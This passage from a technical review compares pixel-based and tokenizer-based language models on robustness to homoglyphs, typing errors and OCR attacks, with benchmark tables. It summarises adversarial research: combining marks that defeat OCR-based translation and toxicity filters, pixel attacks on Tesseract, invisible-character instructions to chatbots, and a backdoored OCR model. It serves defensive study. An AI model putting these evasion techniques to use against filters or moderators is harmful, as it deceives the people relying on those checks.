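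They compared this continuous layout with three others, using small models of 22 million parameters. Starting each word at a new patch raised the GLUE average from 71.0 to 74.7, and using a fixed-width font raised it to 74.4. The best layout, which scored 75.4, started each word at a new patch and put exactly two characters in each patch. With this layout, "growing" always becomes "gr", "ow", "in" and "g", so it shares its first two patches with "grow" and its last two with "walking".

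That small model slightly outperformed the original PIXEL, which is four times as large. At full size, pairs of letters closed about two-thirds of the gap to BERT:

| GLUE task | BERT | PIXEL, continuous | PIXEL, letter pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability | 60.3 | 38.4 | 53.3 |
| Language inference (MNLI) | 84.0 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Sentence similarity | 88.8 | 81.1 | 86.6 |
| Sentiment | 92.6 | 89.6 | 90.4 |
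| Average of all nine | 80.0 | 74.1 | 78.0 |

The new layout makes sequences longer because it leaves part of many patches empty. It also suits some scripts badly. In Arabic, for instance, cutting words into letter pairs can break the joins between letters. Developers also can't change the layout after pretraining without hurting performance. When Lotz and colleagues fine-tuned a small letter-pair model on continuous text, its GLUE average fell from 75.4 to 53.0. A continuous model fine-tuned on letter pairs fell from 71.0 to 61.1.

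Lotz and colleagues measured accuracy but did not repeat the look-alike test. An exact homoglyph still produces the same patch as the original letter. The layout should make wider look-alikes less harmful, because they can no longer push the following words out of place. It probably makes extra characters more harmful, since one additional letter near the start of "growing" changes every pair after it.

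Accents can cause the same problem when a text stores a letter and its accent as separate characters, because the original letter-pair method may draw the two in different patches. Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* by treating a letter and its marks as one unit.

Rendering text as letter pairs also greatly reduces the number of distinct patches, which makes them somewhat like a vocabulary. Lotz and colleagues found that the model, like BERT, represents rare words less distinctly than common ones. A pair that contains an unusual look-alike would be among the rarest patches. Its pixels would still resemble those of the original pair, a similarity that a new entry in BERT's vocabulary would lack, but the model would not have been trained on that patch.

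### More languages and larger models

The original PIXEL was pretrained on almost no Cyrillic text. In *Multilingual Pretraining for Pixel Language Models*, Kesen, Lotz and colleagues (2025) pretrained a letter-pair version, PIXEL-M4, on equal amounts of English, Hindi, Ukrainian and Chinese. It scored 80.5 in Ukrainian and 74.7 in Russian on classifying sentences by topic, compared with 44.4 and 37.7 for the English-only version. Its English score on this task hardly changed (83.9 against 84.3), but its English parsing score fell by 2 points.

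As in the 2023 translation experiments, there was little sign that learning a second alphabet with similar shapes confused the model.

Training on many languages lowers accuracy unless the model is also made larger. In the 2026 study, an English-only PIXEL with 86 million parameters averaged 78.7 on GLUE, while a model of the same size trained on 16 languages averaged 73.3. With 307 million parameters, the 16-language model reached 79.6. Multilingual BERT, with 179 million parameters, also scored 79.6 under the same test procedure, and XLM-R, a multilingual model from 2019, scored 80.8.

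By late 2026, a pixel-based model could match older subword models on clean English, but it needed more parameters to match multilingual BERT, and the subword models in these comparisons were seven or eight years old.

### Fine-tuning that sometimes fails

It can also be hard to get a good result from PIXEL, which benchmark averages don't show. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned PIXEL and BERT on 24,000 examples of language inference. They made ten runs with different random starting conditions at each of six learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model. They counted a run as successful if the model fit its training data reasonably well after ten passes through the data.

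| Learning rate | PIXEL: successful runs | PIXEL: mean accuracy | BERT: successful runs | BERT: mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0 of 10 | 35.6% | 10 of 10 | 67.9% |
| 0.000005 | 8 of 10 | 54.5% | 10 of 10 | 75.4% |
| 0.00001 | 8 of 10 | 59.6% | 10 of 10 | 76.0% |
| 0.00003 | 8 of 10 | 61.5% | 10 of 10 | 77.0% |
| 0.00004 | 9 of 10 | 61.4% | 10 of 10 | 77.0% |
| 0.00005 | 0 of 10 | 36.4% | 10 of 10 | 77.1% |

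Random guessing would score about 33%. Raising the learning rate from 0.00004 to 0.00005 made no difference to BERT but reduced the number of successful PIXEL runs from nine out of ten to none. The failures at the lowest learning rate may just reflect slow learning, since ten epochs is a short time for PIXEL.

In a longer experiment that let PIXEL train for up to 80 epochs, three of its ten runs never got far above chance. The other seven reached their best accuracy after a median of 21 epochs, compared with 3 for BERT with the same seven random seeds. The two models used different training settings, so this comparison is only approximate. In one run, PIXEL stayed near chance for the first ten epochs and then began to improve quickly, so a developer who stopped early, as is normal with BERT, would have concluded that the model didn't work.

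PIXEL also needs more labeled examples. The researchers kept the number of training steps constant and varied the number of different examples:

| Task | Labeled examples | BERT | PIXEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 89.9% | 65.9% |
| Sentiment | 8,000 | 91.9% | 77.9% |
| Sentiment | 24,000 | 92.6% | 80.4% |
| Language inference | 8,000 | 73.4% | 59.4% |
| Language inference | 24,000 | 77.2% | 65.6% |

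On sentiment classification, PIXEL did worse with 24,000 examples than BERT with 2,000. PIXEL's three runs averaged 80.4%. One scored only 68.6%, but the other two, at 85.7% and 86.8%, were also below BERT's 89.9%. For a moderation team that has to label its own examples, this difference would matter more than the gap of a few points on GLUE.

The poor result recurred when Tang and colleagues extended the experiment to ten runs. Eight scored between 85.7% and 88.0%, and two scored about 68%. All ten had fitted their training data almost perfectly, so only testing on separate labeled data would show which ones had failed to generalize.

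The likely cause, as the probes suggested, is that pretraining gives PIXEL useful knowledge, but not in a form that a classifier can use directly. With each pretrained encoder frozen and only a simple classifier trained on top, BERT reached 86.1% on sentiment classification and PIXEL 66.7%. Fine-tuning the whole model raised BERT's score to 92.3% and PIXEL's to 85.9%.

Fine-tuning PIXEL on another language task first may make it more reliable. Tang and colleagues took two random seeds with which PIXEL had failed at language inference and ran each of them five more times from each of three starting points. One of the ten runs from the original model succeeded, compared with all ten when they first fine-tuned PIXEL to recognize paraphrases and nine when they first fine-tuned it to sort Bible verses by topic. The topic task had only 860 examples, so the extra training may not need much data.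 Because they chose seeds that had already failed, the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary run would benefit.

### Typing errors and the point where the models cross

Tang and colleagues then tested robustness without the main weakness of the 2022 experiment. They fine-tuned the models on clean text only, chose the best version of each by its accuracy on clean text, and then added simulated typing errors to the test set at rates of up to 40%. The rate appears to apply to words, because the texts grew by about 30% in BERT tokens at the 40% rate, whereas errors in 40% of all characters would have broken up nearly every word and lengthened the texts much more. PIXEL's patch count fell by about 1%, probably because some typing errors delete letters.

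At the 40% rate, PIXEL's relative loss was 3.5% in sentiment and 7.2% in language inference, compared with 20.4% and 23.7% for BERT. PIXEL looks far better by this measure, but relative loss doesn't account for each model's starting score, and the comparison is different in absolute scores. RoBERTa, in the last row for each task, has much the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer on far more text.

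| Task and model | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: BERT | 92.3 | 89.9 | 87.5 | 84.2 | 73.5 |
| Sentiment: PIXEL | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| Sentiment: RoBERTa | 93.9 | 93.3 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 86.1 |
| Inference: BERT | 76.2 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 65.5 | 58.1 |
| Inference: PIXEL | 62.2 | 60.9 | 61.1 | 60.5 | 57.8 |
| Inference: RoBERTa | 83.2 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 67.2 |

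In sentiment analysis, BERT is more accurate than PIXEL at a 20% error rate but less accurate at 40%. If accuracy changes linearly between those rates, PIXEL overtakes BERT at about 24%. In natural language inference, BERT stays ahead at every rate tested, though its lead shrinks from 14 points to 0.3. RoBERTa beats PIXEL at every rate in both tasks. For ordinary typing errors, then, better pretraining of a subword model helped more than switching to pixels.

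Most real texts are also fairly clean. In sentiment analysis, PIXEL scores 6.8 points lower than BERT on clean texts and 9.1 points higher on texts with errors at the 40% rate. In a mix of the two, PIXEL would do better overall only if more than 43% of the texts had errors at that rate.

Regular layouts may make the letter-pair models somewhat less robust, but the evidence is weak. At the 40% rate, PIXEL-M4 lost 7.8 points in sentiment and 8.0 in language inference, compared with 3.0 and 4.4 for the original PIXEL. The layout may not be responsible, because PIXEL-M4 also had different training data and the small English letter-pair model lost only 4.1 and 4.6 points.

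None of these errors were homoglyphs, which would probably have given different results. A typing error visibly changes the word but uses ordinary letters, so BERT can still split the word into known pieces. A Cyrillic look-alike barely changes the image but can turn the whole word into an unknown token. With homoglyphs, BERT should therefore lose more accuracy than it did here and PIXEL less, so their accuracies would cross at a lower error rate. RoBERTa splits text into bytes when it has no larger piece, so it would not lose whole words, but look-alikes can still cause errors, as they did for the detector in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*.

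Homoglyphs are also much easier to repair than typing errors. A lookup table can replace most of them with the intended characters before BERT or RoBERTa processes the text, whereas correcting a misspelling requires guessing the intended word. PIXEL's advantage over an unprotected subword model is thus likely to be largest on homoglyph attacks, which are also the easiest to protect a subword model against.

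## Models that combine word images with a tokenizer, 2025 and 2026

Most language models in use today write text, which PIXEL can't do. A model that writes predicts the next piece of text over and over, adding each prediction to what it has already produced. To train one, developers normally need a fixed list of possible next pieces, because the training loss depends on the probability that the model gave to the correct entry:

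loss = −log P(tᵢ₊₁ | t₁, …, tᵢ)

Image patches don't come from a fixed list, as tokens do. Even in black and white, a patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 2²⁵⁶ possible forms. PIXAR, a 2024 model that writes in patches, needs OCR to turn its output back into characters. Tokens may also suit some tasks better. *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings* (2026) compares tokens, bytes and pixels on the same sentences in thirteen languages. Pixels preserved the surface form of a text best, but tokens worked best for predicting its topic.

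Several groups have therefore kept images for the model's input but returned to tokens for its output. Whether such a model still resists homoglyphs depends on when the tokenizer runs. If it splits the input text before the software renders it as images, a homoglyph can change how the text is split.

### One picture per token

Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, gave every token its own picture. Their model works in four steps:

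1. A byte-pair tokenizer, trained on English, cuts the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 32,001.
2. The software draws each token as a grayscale image 20 pixels high and 50 wide, enlarging short tokens and shrinking long ones to fit.
3. A learned linear projection turns the 1,000 pixel values into an embedding of 768 numbers.
4. A 12-layer Transformer, built like Meta's LLaMA, reads the embeddings and predicts the identification number of the next token.

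To save time, the program draws the whole vocabulary once and stores the images in a table. On clean text, the model therefore looks up a stored item by token number, just as a text model does. The difference lies in which embeddings it can learn. A text model of this size learns 32,001 × 768 separate numbers, or about 24.6 million. Here, all the embeddings come from one set of 768,000 weights:

E = R · W

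The matrix R (32,001 by 1,000) holds the images, and the matrix W (1,000 by 768) projects them to embeddings. As in VELMo, nearly identical images therefore get nearly identical embeddings, even if the model saw only one of them in training.

On clean text, a token's picture may do little more than identify the token. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, which uses pictures of whole tokens, reports that a model still learned when random black-and-white noise replaced the pictures, but five to ten times more slowly.

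### Perplexity and sentiment under attack

Yang and colleagues compared their model with a text model of similar size. They trained each model on English Wikipedia and books for only five hours on one graphics processor. They then replaced characters in LAMBADA, a collection of English passages, with substitutes from an existing list of character replacements. The table gives perplexity, and the rate is the share of characters replaced.

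| Characters replaced | Text model | Image model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 269 | 139 |
| 10% | 18,581 | 185 |
| 20% | 46,543 | 242 |
| 30% | 63,840 | 311 |
| 40% | 73,288 | 393 |
| 50% | 79,457 | 485 |

Compared with clean text, replacing half of the characters multiplies the image model's perplexity by 3.5 and the text model's by 295. With a fifth of the characters replaced, the image model still does better than the text model on clean text.

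Its lead on clean text may not last through longer training. In Xiang and Guan's Chinese experiments, character images gave a lead only early in training.

For sentiment classification, Yang and colleagues attached a classifier to each model and trained only the classifier on SST-2, a set of film reviews. They report that noise lowered accuracy by 0.3 for the image model and 0.6 for the text model, recall by 0.2 and 0.6, and precision by 0.4 and 0.5.

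The text model's accuracy falls to 40% or less, whether the 0.6 drop means 60 percentage points or 60% of the clean score. This is strange because SST-2 has two labels in roughly equal numbers, so a classifier that can no longer read its input should drift toward the roughly 50% it would get by guessing. Yang and colleagues don't comment on this, and until someone explains it, the sentiment result is weak evidence for the size of the advantage.

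A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of exactly 32,001. At rates of 20% and above, the text model has a higher perplexity than that, so it must be giving extremely low probabilities to the tokens that the test counts as correct. This raises the question of what those tokens are.

### One look-alike, three pieces

The image model's results depend on the assumption that the tokenizer splits the altered sentence exactly as it split the clean one. Yang and colleagues state this assumption in their paper's limitations, acknowledge that it usually wouldn't hold in practice, and leave the problem to future work.

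Their example sentence, "an apple a day keeps doctor away", shows what the assumption leaves out. Suppose an attacker replaces the first letter of "away" with Cyrillic а. The word now begins with the bytes D0 B0 instead of 61. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026) describes how a tokenizer can split this letter into two tokens, one for a space plus D0 and another for B0. The tokenizer keeps the letter whole only if its vocabulary includes the merge that joins the two parts. *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* points out that tokenizers trained mostly on English have few Cyrillic merges. The table shows the possible splits, leaving out the space.

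| Input | Tokens | What the image model receives |
|---|---|---|
| away, clean | away | One picture of the word |
| аway, as the test assumes | аway | One picture, almost the same |
| аway, if the vocabulary has Cyrillic а | а + way | Two pictures |
| аway, if it has only the bytes | D0 + B0 + way | Two placeholders and a picture of "way" |

No font can draw half a character, so the last row loses the letter's shape. The intact letters change too, because the software enlarges "way" to fill the frame, giving its letters a different size and position from those in "away". The projection has separate weights for every pixel, so these changes affect the embedding. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* fitted tokens into squares of one size, and the resulting embeddings clustered by token length. Splitting a word can therefore change its image far more than the look-alike character did.

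High replacement rates leave hardly any words intact. If each letter has a 50% chance of being replaced, only 3% of five-letter words stay unchanged. Even ordinary typing errors split words into more tokens in tests by Tang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2025 model.

The assumption also makes the comparison uneven. Yang and colleagues attribute the text model's failure to receiving the altered sentence as a different sequence of tokens. The text model then also has to predict those tokens, even though the letter swaps are random and can't be foreseen. The image model's output list has no entries for altered words, so its correct answers are presumably the original tokens. If so, only the text model has to predict altered text, which would account for much of the gap between 485 and 79,457 and for the text model doing worse than blind guessing. A fair test would score both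 models on predicting the original next word.

The tokenizer splits unfamiliar characters in only one of the paper's experiments. On unaltered Russian text, the image model's perplexity was 298,420 and the text model's was 1,302,480. The image model's perplexity on English from the same collection was 279. Neither model had learned Russian, so most of this gap reflects the language, but rendering the tokens as images clearly didn't make up for the tokenizer's poor splitting of the alphabet. The image model did much better on Chinese, with a perplexity of 7,606 compared with the text model's 424,341.

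The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a single linear layer over pixels lets a small model tolerate heavy substitution if the text is divided into the right units. In practice, something has to supply those units. A program could find the original divisions by first recovering the original characters, but then it might as well give the model the clean text, on which the perplexity is 139 instead of 485.

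Splitting text at spaces is more promising, since swapping a letter doesn't move a space. The 2025 design can already draw words that are missing from its stored table. Most common English words are single tokens, so drawing each altered word whole would nearly reproduce the test's conditions for those words. The tokenizer normally splits longer words into pieces, so drawing them whole would give the model a kind of image it wasn't trained on. Yang and colleagues did not try splitting at spaces.

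Chinese mostly avoids the difficulty, because a model can treat each character as a unit. *One Image, No Tokens* draws 256 characters on a 16 by 16 grid, and its model picks the next one from a list of about 3,000. Replacing a character with a look-alike changes one square and leaves the others in place. The visual model predicted 42.9% of next characters correctly, against 35.5% for ordinary embeddings, but the advantage didn't carry over directly to English. The paper's robustness test hid characters behind gray squares during training and measured accuracy on clean text, so it provides little evidence about homoglyphs. With 10% of the characters hidden, the visual model was more accurate after ten passes through the data (29.0% against 26.4%), but with 20% hidden it was less accurate (20.9% against 26.7%).

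### DualGPT and the tokenizer at the output

*Autoregressive Pre-Training on Pixels and Texts* (2024) introduced DualGPT, which learns from both rendered text and tokens. It has one output for predicting the next image patch and another for the next token. In *Does Visual Rendering Bypass Tokenization?*, Susanto, Wijanarko and colleagues (2026) asked whether reading images lets such a model avoid its tokenizer's weaknesses.

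DualGPT was trained to convert images of text in Indonesian scripts into Latin letters. One version used the tokenizer of Llama 2, a Meta model trained mostly on English. The other used custom tokenizers based on the written units of the Javanese or Sundanese script. Scores are in chrF++, which measures overlap with the correct text on a 100-point scale.

| Language | Llama 2 tokenizer | Custom tokenizer |
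|---|---|---|
| Javanese | 64.8 | 95.0 |
| Sundanese | 78.2 | 95.6 |
| Balinese | 43.9 | 64.4 |

Neither version reached 10 on a fourth language, Lampung, which had only 945 training examples. The Llama 2 tokenizer had looked like the better choice by the usual measures, because it had no unknown tokens in any of the languages and needed 46 tokens for an average Javanese text, compared with 65 for the custom one.

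The table reports a single training run per version, and the custom tokenizers' advantage is less consistent on other measures. In Balinese, the custom tokenizer produced 132 word errors per 100 words, compared with 86 for Llama 2's, although the test consists mainly of very short entries. Susanto and colleagues used conversion tools to produce both the images and the custom units from Latin text, so the units line up closely with the symbols in the images. This makes matching them easier, which may account for part of the gain.

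Susanto and colleagues conclude that adding a tokenizer brings back the problem that rendering was supposed to remove. This conclusion needs qualifying for homoglyphs, because in this task the model reads only pixels, and the tokenizer determines how it writes the answer. A Cyrillic а that the font draws exactly like a Latin a would still produce the same input as the Latin letter. The study shows that a poor tokenizer can limit what a pixel-reading model writes. Yang's model has a different weakness, because its tokenizer splits the text before the model processes it. DualGPT would share this weakness whenever it received ordinary text instead of an image.

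### Pictures of words for an existing model

Pixel-level fallback, a 2025 system by Lotz and colleagues, adds a small image-reading network to an already trained language model. For text that the tokenizer covers poorly, this network bypasses the tokenizer and supplies the embeddings itself.

The software splits the text into words, using spaces in languages that have them. It draws each word as overlapping pairs of letters, so that "Happy" becomes "Ha", "ap", "pp" and "py". A four-layer Transformer processes each word's pairs separately from other words, averages the results and converts them into one embedding per word. The language model receives these embeddings alongside its token embeddings and outputs tokens. Training first adjusts only the new network, then adjusts it together with the language model.

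The researchers tested the fallback network on translation into English with three chat models that work mainly in English. With the smallest model (360 million parameters), the network raised the chrF++ score from 53.9 to 56.0 for Russian and from 36.5 to 48.6 for Thai. With the largest (3.8 billion), it raised the Russian score only from 57.9 to 58.2. A similar network that read bytes instead of images reached 46.9 on Thai with the smallest model, so most of the Thai improvement came from the extra encoder, and the images added a little more.

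The network has 92 million parameters, so it adds proportionally less computation as the main model grows. Each time in the table is a multiple of the same model's time without the network.

| Language model | Training time | Translation time: Hindi | Russian | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million parameters | about 1.75 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 1.7 billion | about 1.42 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
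| 3.8 billion | about 1.19 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

Translation gets faster because each word takes one embedding instead of several tokens. Clean English would benefit much less, since most of its words are already one or two tokens. Look-alike characters can split a word into more tokens, but the word would still take one embedding, so an attack could not slow the model this way.

Lotz and colleagues did not test altered text. Their closest evidence concerns BERT's "unknown" marker, which look-alike characters can also trigger. A fallback network raised BERT's average score for finding names in text in ten Indian languages from 35.1 to 65.2 out of 100. The gains were generally larger in languages where BERT had marked more of the text as unknown.

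The system can also mix the two kinds of input, sending plain ASCII text (unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation) to the tokenizer and everything else to the image network. This could make a convenient homoglyph filter. A word containing a Cyrillic letter would go to the image network without anyone having to list the look-alikes, and genuine Russian text would also go there without being corrupted. Leetspeak that uses ordinary digits would still go to the tokenizer, and an attacker could break up words by inserting spaces.

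Combining word images with a tokenizer may not work well, however. On sentences that mix Hindi and English, sending the English words to the tokenizer was never better than drawing all the words as images, even though the language model had already been trained on English. A simple classifier perfectly separated the word-image embeddings from the token embeddings. When the researchers added a training objective that pulled the two groups together, the distance between their centers shrank from 40.7 to 2.6, but the translation score fell from 43.3 to 38.4.

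The language model therefore treats a picture of "away" differently from the token "away". To use the fallback against homoglyphs, a defender would have to train it on English words, and probably on the specific task. Lotz and colleagues took a network trained on Hindi translation and reused it to classify texts by topic in ten languages that share Hindi's script. The two smaller models improved, but the largest dropped from 69.3% to 45.6% accuracy, possibly because the network had adapted too closely to translation.

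## Attacks on models that read rendered text

The developers' own tests of VELMo, PIXEL and the translation models did not include an adaptive attacker, who tries many versions of a text and keeps what works. In 2023, a group led from Cambridge ran this kind of attack on one of the translation models and on a simpler visual defense that several of the same researchers had proposed two years earlier. That defense uses OCR to read the rendered text, then passes the result to an ordinary text model.

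### OCR as a filter

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) attacked language software with changes that readers can't see. Besides homoglyphs, they used invisible characters, backspaces that erase a character on display but leave it in the stored text, and control characters that change the order in which text is displayed. In one example, the stored text contains the digits 4321 and a control character that reverses them, so a reader sees "Send money to account 1234". The translation model processed the digits in their stored order, so its French translation named account 4321.

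To close the gap between stored and displayed text, the researchers rendered the text as an image, read the image with OCR and gave the result to the original model, which needs no retraining. They rendered the text in Unifont, a font that covers much of Unicode, and read it with Tesseract, fine-tuned on that font. They tested this defense on an English–French translation model published by Facebook, using 500 altered sentences for each kind of attack.

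The defense stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or backspaces, and most homoglyph attacks. It lowered the BLEU score on unaltered text by 6.2%, because Tesseract sometimes misread that text. Tesseract misread homoglyphs more often, so the defense weakened as their number grew.

OCR was only partly responsible for the defense's success. The program resolved each sentence's control characters before drawing it, so the backspaces and reordering had already taken effect when Tesseract received the image. A program can do this without drawing the text, and can use a list to find and delete invisible characters, so homoglyphs are the main reason to use OCR. Boucher and colleagues note that a good table of look-alikes would have a similar effect, but they consider it daunting to build one for all of Unicode.

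Rendering handles invisible characters well because they have no glyph and leave nothing in the image, so nobody has to list them. It also preserves the legitimate visible effects that some of them have, which deletion would destroy. For example, the zero-width non-joiner keeps apart two letters that would otherwise join. The result still depends on the font, since a font designer may give an "invisible" character a visible symbol, and most systems draw a box for any character the font lacks.

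Invisible characters have become a larger concern since 2021 because they can carry whole messages. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested five leading language models on instructions encoded in invisible characters, which models can sometimes decode. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that invisible characters and homoglyphs survived delivery by text message, and that the altered messages looked the same as the originals on Android phones and iPhones. A spam filter that worked from an image of the message would receive what the phone's owner sees.

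In the 2021 test, the researchers built the altered sentences to fool only the translation model, then checked whether OCR repaired them. The test's major gap was that they did not search for sentences that would also fool the OCR program.

### Five small marks

Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) ran that search in *When Vision Fails* using combining marks, Unicode characters that add an accent or similar sign to the preceding letter. Unicode has ready-made accented characters such as é for only some letters, but a combining mark can go on any letter, and several can stack on the same one. An attacker who controls only the text can't set individual pixels, but can use these marks to add a little ink in chosen places.

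The researchers added up to five marks to each text, choosing from 73 that their font supported. A search program tried about 350 versions of each text and compared them using only the target's output.

They made 500 altered texts for each number of marks. The table shows the results for five marks. chrF, like chrF++, measures overlap with the correct translation on a 100-point scale.

| System | Measure | No marks | Five marks | Relative loss |
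|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrOCR, an OCR model from Microsoft | Character edits per sentence | 0 | 12 | – |
| TrOCR, then Facebook's English–French model | chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 | 60% |
| TrOCR, then IBM's toxic-comment classifier | Accuracy | 87.6% | 31.8% | 64% |
| The 2021 visual translation model, German–English | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 | 58% |
| Question answering with Google's CANINE | F1 | 67.6 | 5.0 | 93% |

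CANINE is the only system in the table that reads codepoints instead of images. The researchers ran all five systems on their own machines, and the company names show who published the models. The 2021 paper attacked live services, including Google Translate and Google's Perspective API for detecting toxic comments, but those tests did not involve a visual defense.

The damage grew with the number of marks. Two were enough to push the toxic-comment classifier's accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing, which is possible because the attack searches for marks that make the classifier mislabel each comment. The classifier wrongly allowed a marked version of "Your house is ugly, too" and wrongly flagged a marked version of "Pic of the day Wednesday". Getting toxic comments allowed is more useful to attackers, since false flags mostly get their own posts blocked.

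Leaving out all five marks would account for at most five of TrOCR's 12 edits, so it must also have misread letters.

An attack limited to five marks can damage every word in a short sentence such as "The tub leaked water", but it leaves most words in a long news sentence intact. This makes the 60% loss in translation more striking than the errors on short sentences.

The result for the visual translation model looks much worse than the results of its developers' own tests. When Salesky and colleagues added vowel marks throughout Arabic sentences, their model lost about 20% of its BLEU score. The two tests used different languages, measures and marks, and the Arabic marks were ones a writer might really use, so the search explains only part of the difference.

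The 2023 paper doesn't show how large that part is, because it reports no results for marks placed at random. A rough count suggests that harmful placements are common. There are 40 × 73 = 2,920 ways to add one mark to a 40-letter sentence, and nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ ways to add five. The search found damaging versions after about 350 attempts, so they can't be very rare.

The paper also does not report how the translation model and the classifier handle the same marks without OCR. The results show that visual defenses can fail badly, but not that they fail more often than the models they protect.

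### What people made of the marks

To check that people still understood the text, Boucher and colleagues asked 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to retype short sentences without the marks. They discarded six poor responses, and between 93.3% and 97.9% of the remaining 194 people got each sentence right. Most mistakes replaced a word with a similar one, such as "tube" for "tub".

The participants also judged whether twelve marked comments were toxic. The researchers had picked six that the OCR-protected classifier got right and six that it got wrong. On the six it got wrong, between 94% and 99% of people gave the correct answer. The lowest figure across all twelve was 80%, for "this band sucks anyways", probably because people disagreed about what counts as toxic rather than about what the words were.

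Nobody in the study read the sentences without marks, so it doesn't show how much the marks slowed or confused people. The sentences were also short and hand-picked. Still, the study supports the main claim that people can read text that defeats these systems. Unlike an exact homoglyph, the odd accents would be noticeable, so a human moderator could easily spot the tampering.

Two 2026 studies tested newer pixel-based models without searching for the most harmful character changes. Tang and colleagues simulated ordinary typing errors. *MIXAR* replaced characters with random look-alikes, and at an attack ratio of 0.1 its models kept 54% to 83% of their clean accuracy, compared with 26% to 56% for models with tokenizers. At worst, the pixel-based models lost almost half of their accuracy to changes that barely altered the image. An attacker who did search could probably do more damage.

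### When the attacker supplies the image

Attacks on OCR that alter the image itself are older. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) used full access to the Tesseract model to change pixels in images of printed words so that it would read each word as its opposite. The attack succeeded on 79% to 97% of 120 word pairs, depending on the font. Tesseract read "hire" as "fire" and "glad" as "sad", though the images still clearly showed the original words.

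The method also worked on whole documents. In an email about NATO, changing two words made Tesseract report that the United States would decrease its forces instead of increasing them. In another email, Tesseract read the date of a dinner as Thursday, May 21 instead of Tuesday, May 19. The errors also affected software that processed Tesseract's output. A sentiment classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 5% on 250 short film reviews that it had previously labeled correctly.

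These attacks were fragile. A change that worked on two letters in one word might fail on the same letters in another, because Tesseract reads a whole line at a time. Changes strong enough to survive printing and scanning usually made the image so noisy that Tesseract rejected it, although Song and Shmatikov succeeded with one word. Stray pixels also stand out on a white page, so *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* (2020) disguised the changes as a watermark.

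Newer models often answer questions about a document from its image, without a separate OCR step. *Counterfeit Answers* (2025) attacked such models and changed several answers about the same document at once.

Attacks are harder when the attacker can't inspect the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, attacked DeepSeek-OCR using only the text it returned, with up to 181 queries per page. They could change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The attack failed on all nine test pages, and attempts to make the model output text chosen by the attacker also failed.

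However, an attack counted as successful only if the page's transcription had a similarity of 0.05 or less to the original transcription, on a scale where identical texts score 1. A separate demonstration page missed this threshold, scoring 0.057, even though the attack sent the model into a loop that stretched its output from 7,775 to 27,411 characters. The attack's nine failures therefore don't show that DeepSeek-OCR read those pages correctly.

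Context helps some OCR models withstand small changes to an image. In *AIRRI* (2026), GOT-OCR misread about 20% of the characters in lightly altered images of single lines, while Tesseract misread about 5%. When GOT-OCR received the whole page, its error rate was close to zero.

The two channels give an attacker very different amounts of freedom:

| | Text only | Supplied image |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker chooses | Codepoints | Every pixel |
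| The defender chooses | Font, size and background | How to process the image |
| Strongest result above | Five marks cut translation scores by about 60% | Tesseract outputs a word the attacker chose |
| Access to the model | Output only | Complete |
| Cleaning | Can delete or replace characters | Has no characters to work on |

An image of a line of text 23 pixels high and 200 wide has 4,600 pixels. If each pixel can change by up to eight gray levels, it has at least nine possible values, the minimum being for pure white or black pixels, which can change in only one direction. An attacker can therefore choose from at least 9⁴⁶⁰⁰ images, a number with more than 4,000 digits, while the number of ways to place five combining marks has 16 digits. The larger space makes it possible to aim for a particular wrong word, which nobody has shown with combining marks.

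An attacker can also alter digital text so that OCR software misreads it once it is printed. Boucher and colleagues describe a company that must hand over printed documents in a lawsuit and adds marks to the text before printing. The other side's lawyers can read the pages, but their OCR software misreads key words, so searches miss them. The lawyers can't delete the marks as characters because they received only printed copies.

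OCR software can itself be compromised. *Invisible Threats* (2023) studies OCR models with a backdoor that inserts invisible characters when an image contains a certain pattern. The text still looks normal to a reader, but the next model receives the kind of characters that OCR was supposed to filter out. Removing invisible characters from the OCR output before using it would guard against this.

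### Look-alikes that should stay different

Visual models resist exact homoglyphs because they can't distinguish them from the characters they imitate. This is useful when what matters is how a person reads the text, as with an insult, but it is a weakness when another program will act on the codepoints.

Web addresses are the clearest case. If an attacker writes "pаypаl" with two Cyrillic letters, the address can lead to a different site, but it looks like the real name to a phishing filter that works from an image. Most browsers display such names in Punycode, which encodes them using only basic Latin characters, so this one appears as "xn--pypl-53dc". A filter could do the same conversion before rendering the address.

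Punycode doesn't help when both characters are basic Latin. In July 2000, scammers collected PayPal passwords through an address that spelled "PayPal" with a capital I instead of the lowercase l. Some browsers now show addresses in lowercase, so the false name appears as "paypai".

Passwords and access keys raise the same problem, because a login system compares codepoints and a password with a Cyrillic а won't match one with a Latin a. A model that copies a password from an image has to guess between them, and in many fonts also between I, l and 1. In ordinary text the surrounding words show which character is meant, but a random password has no such context. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy fell from about 90% to 20% when language cues were removed from a text. Traditional OCR programs were much less affected. The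 study corrupted words and sentences and did not test passwords, but meaningless strings are unlikely to be easier to read.

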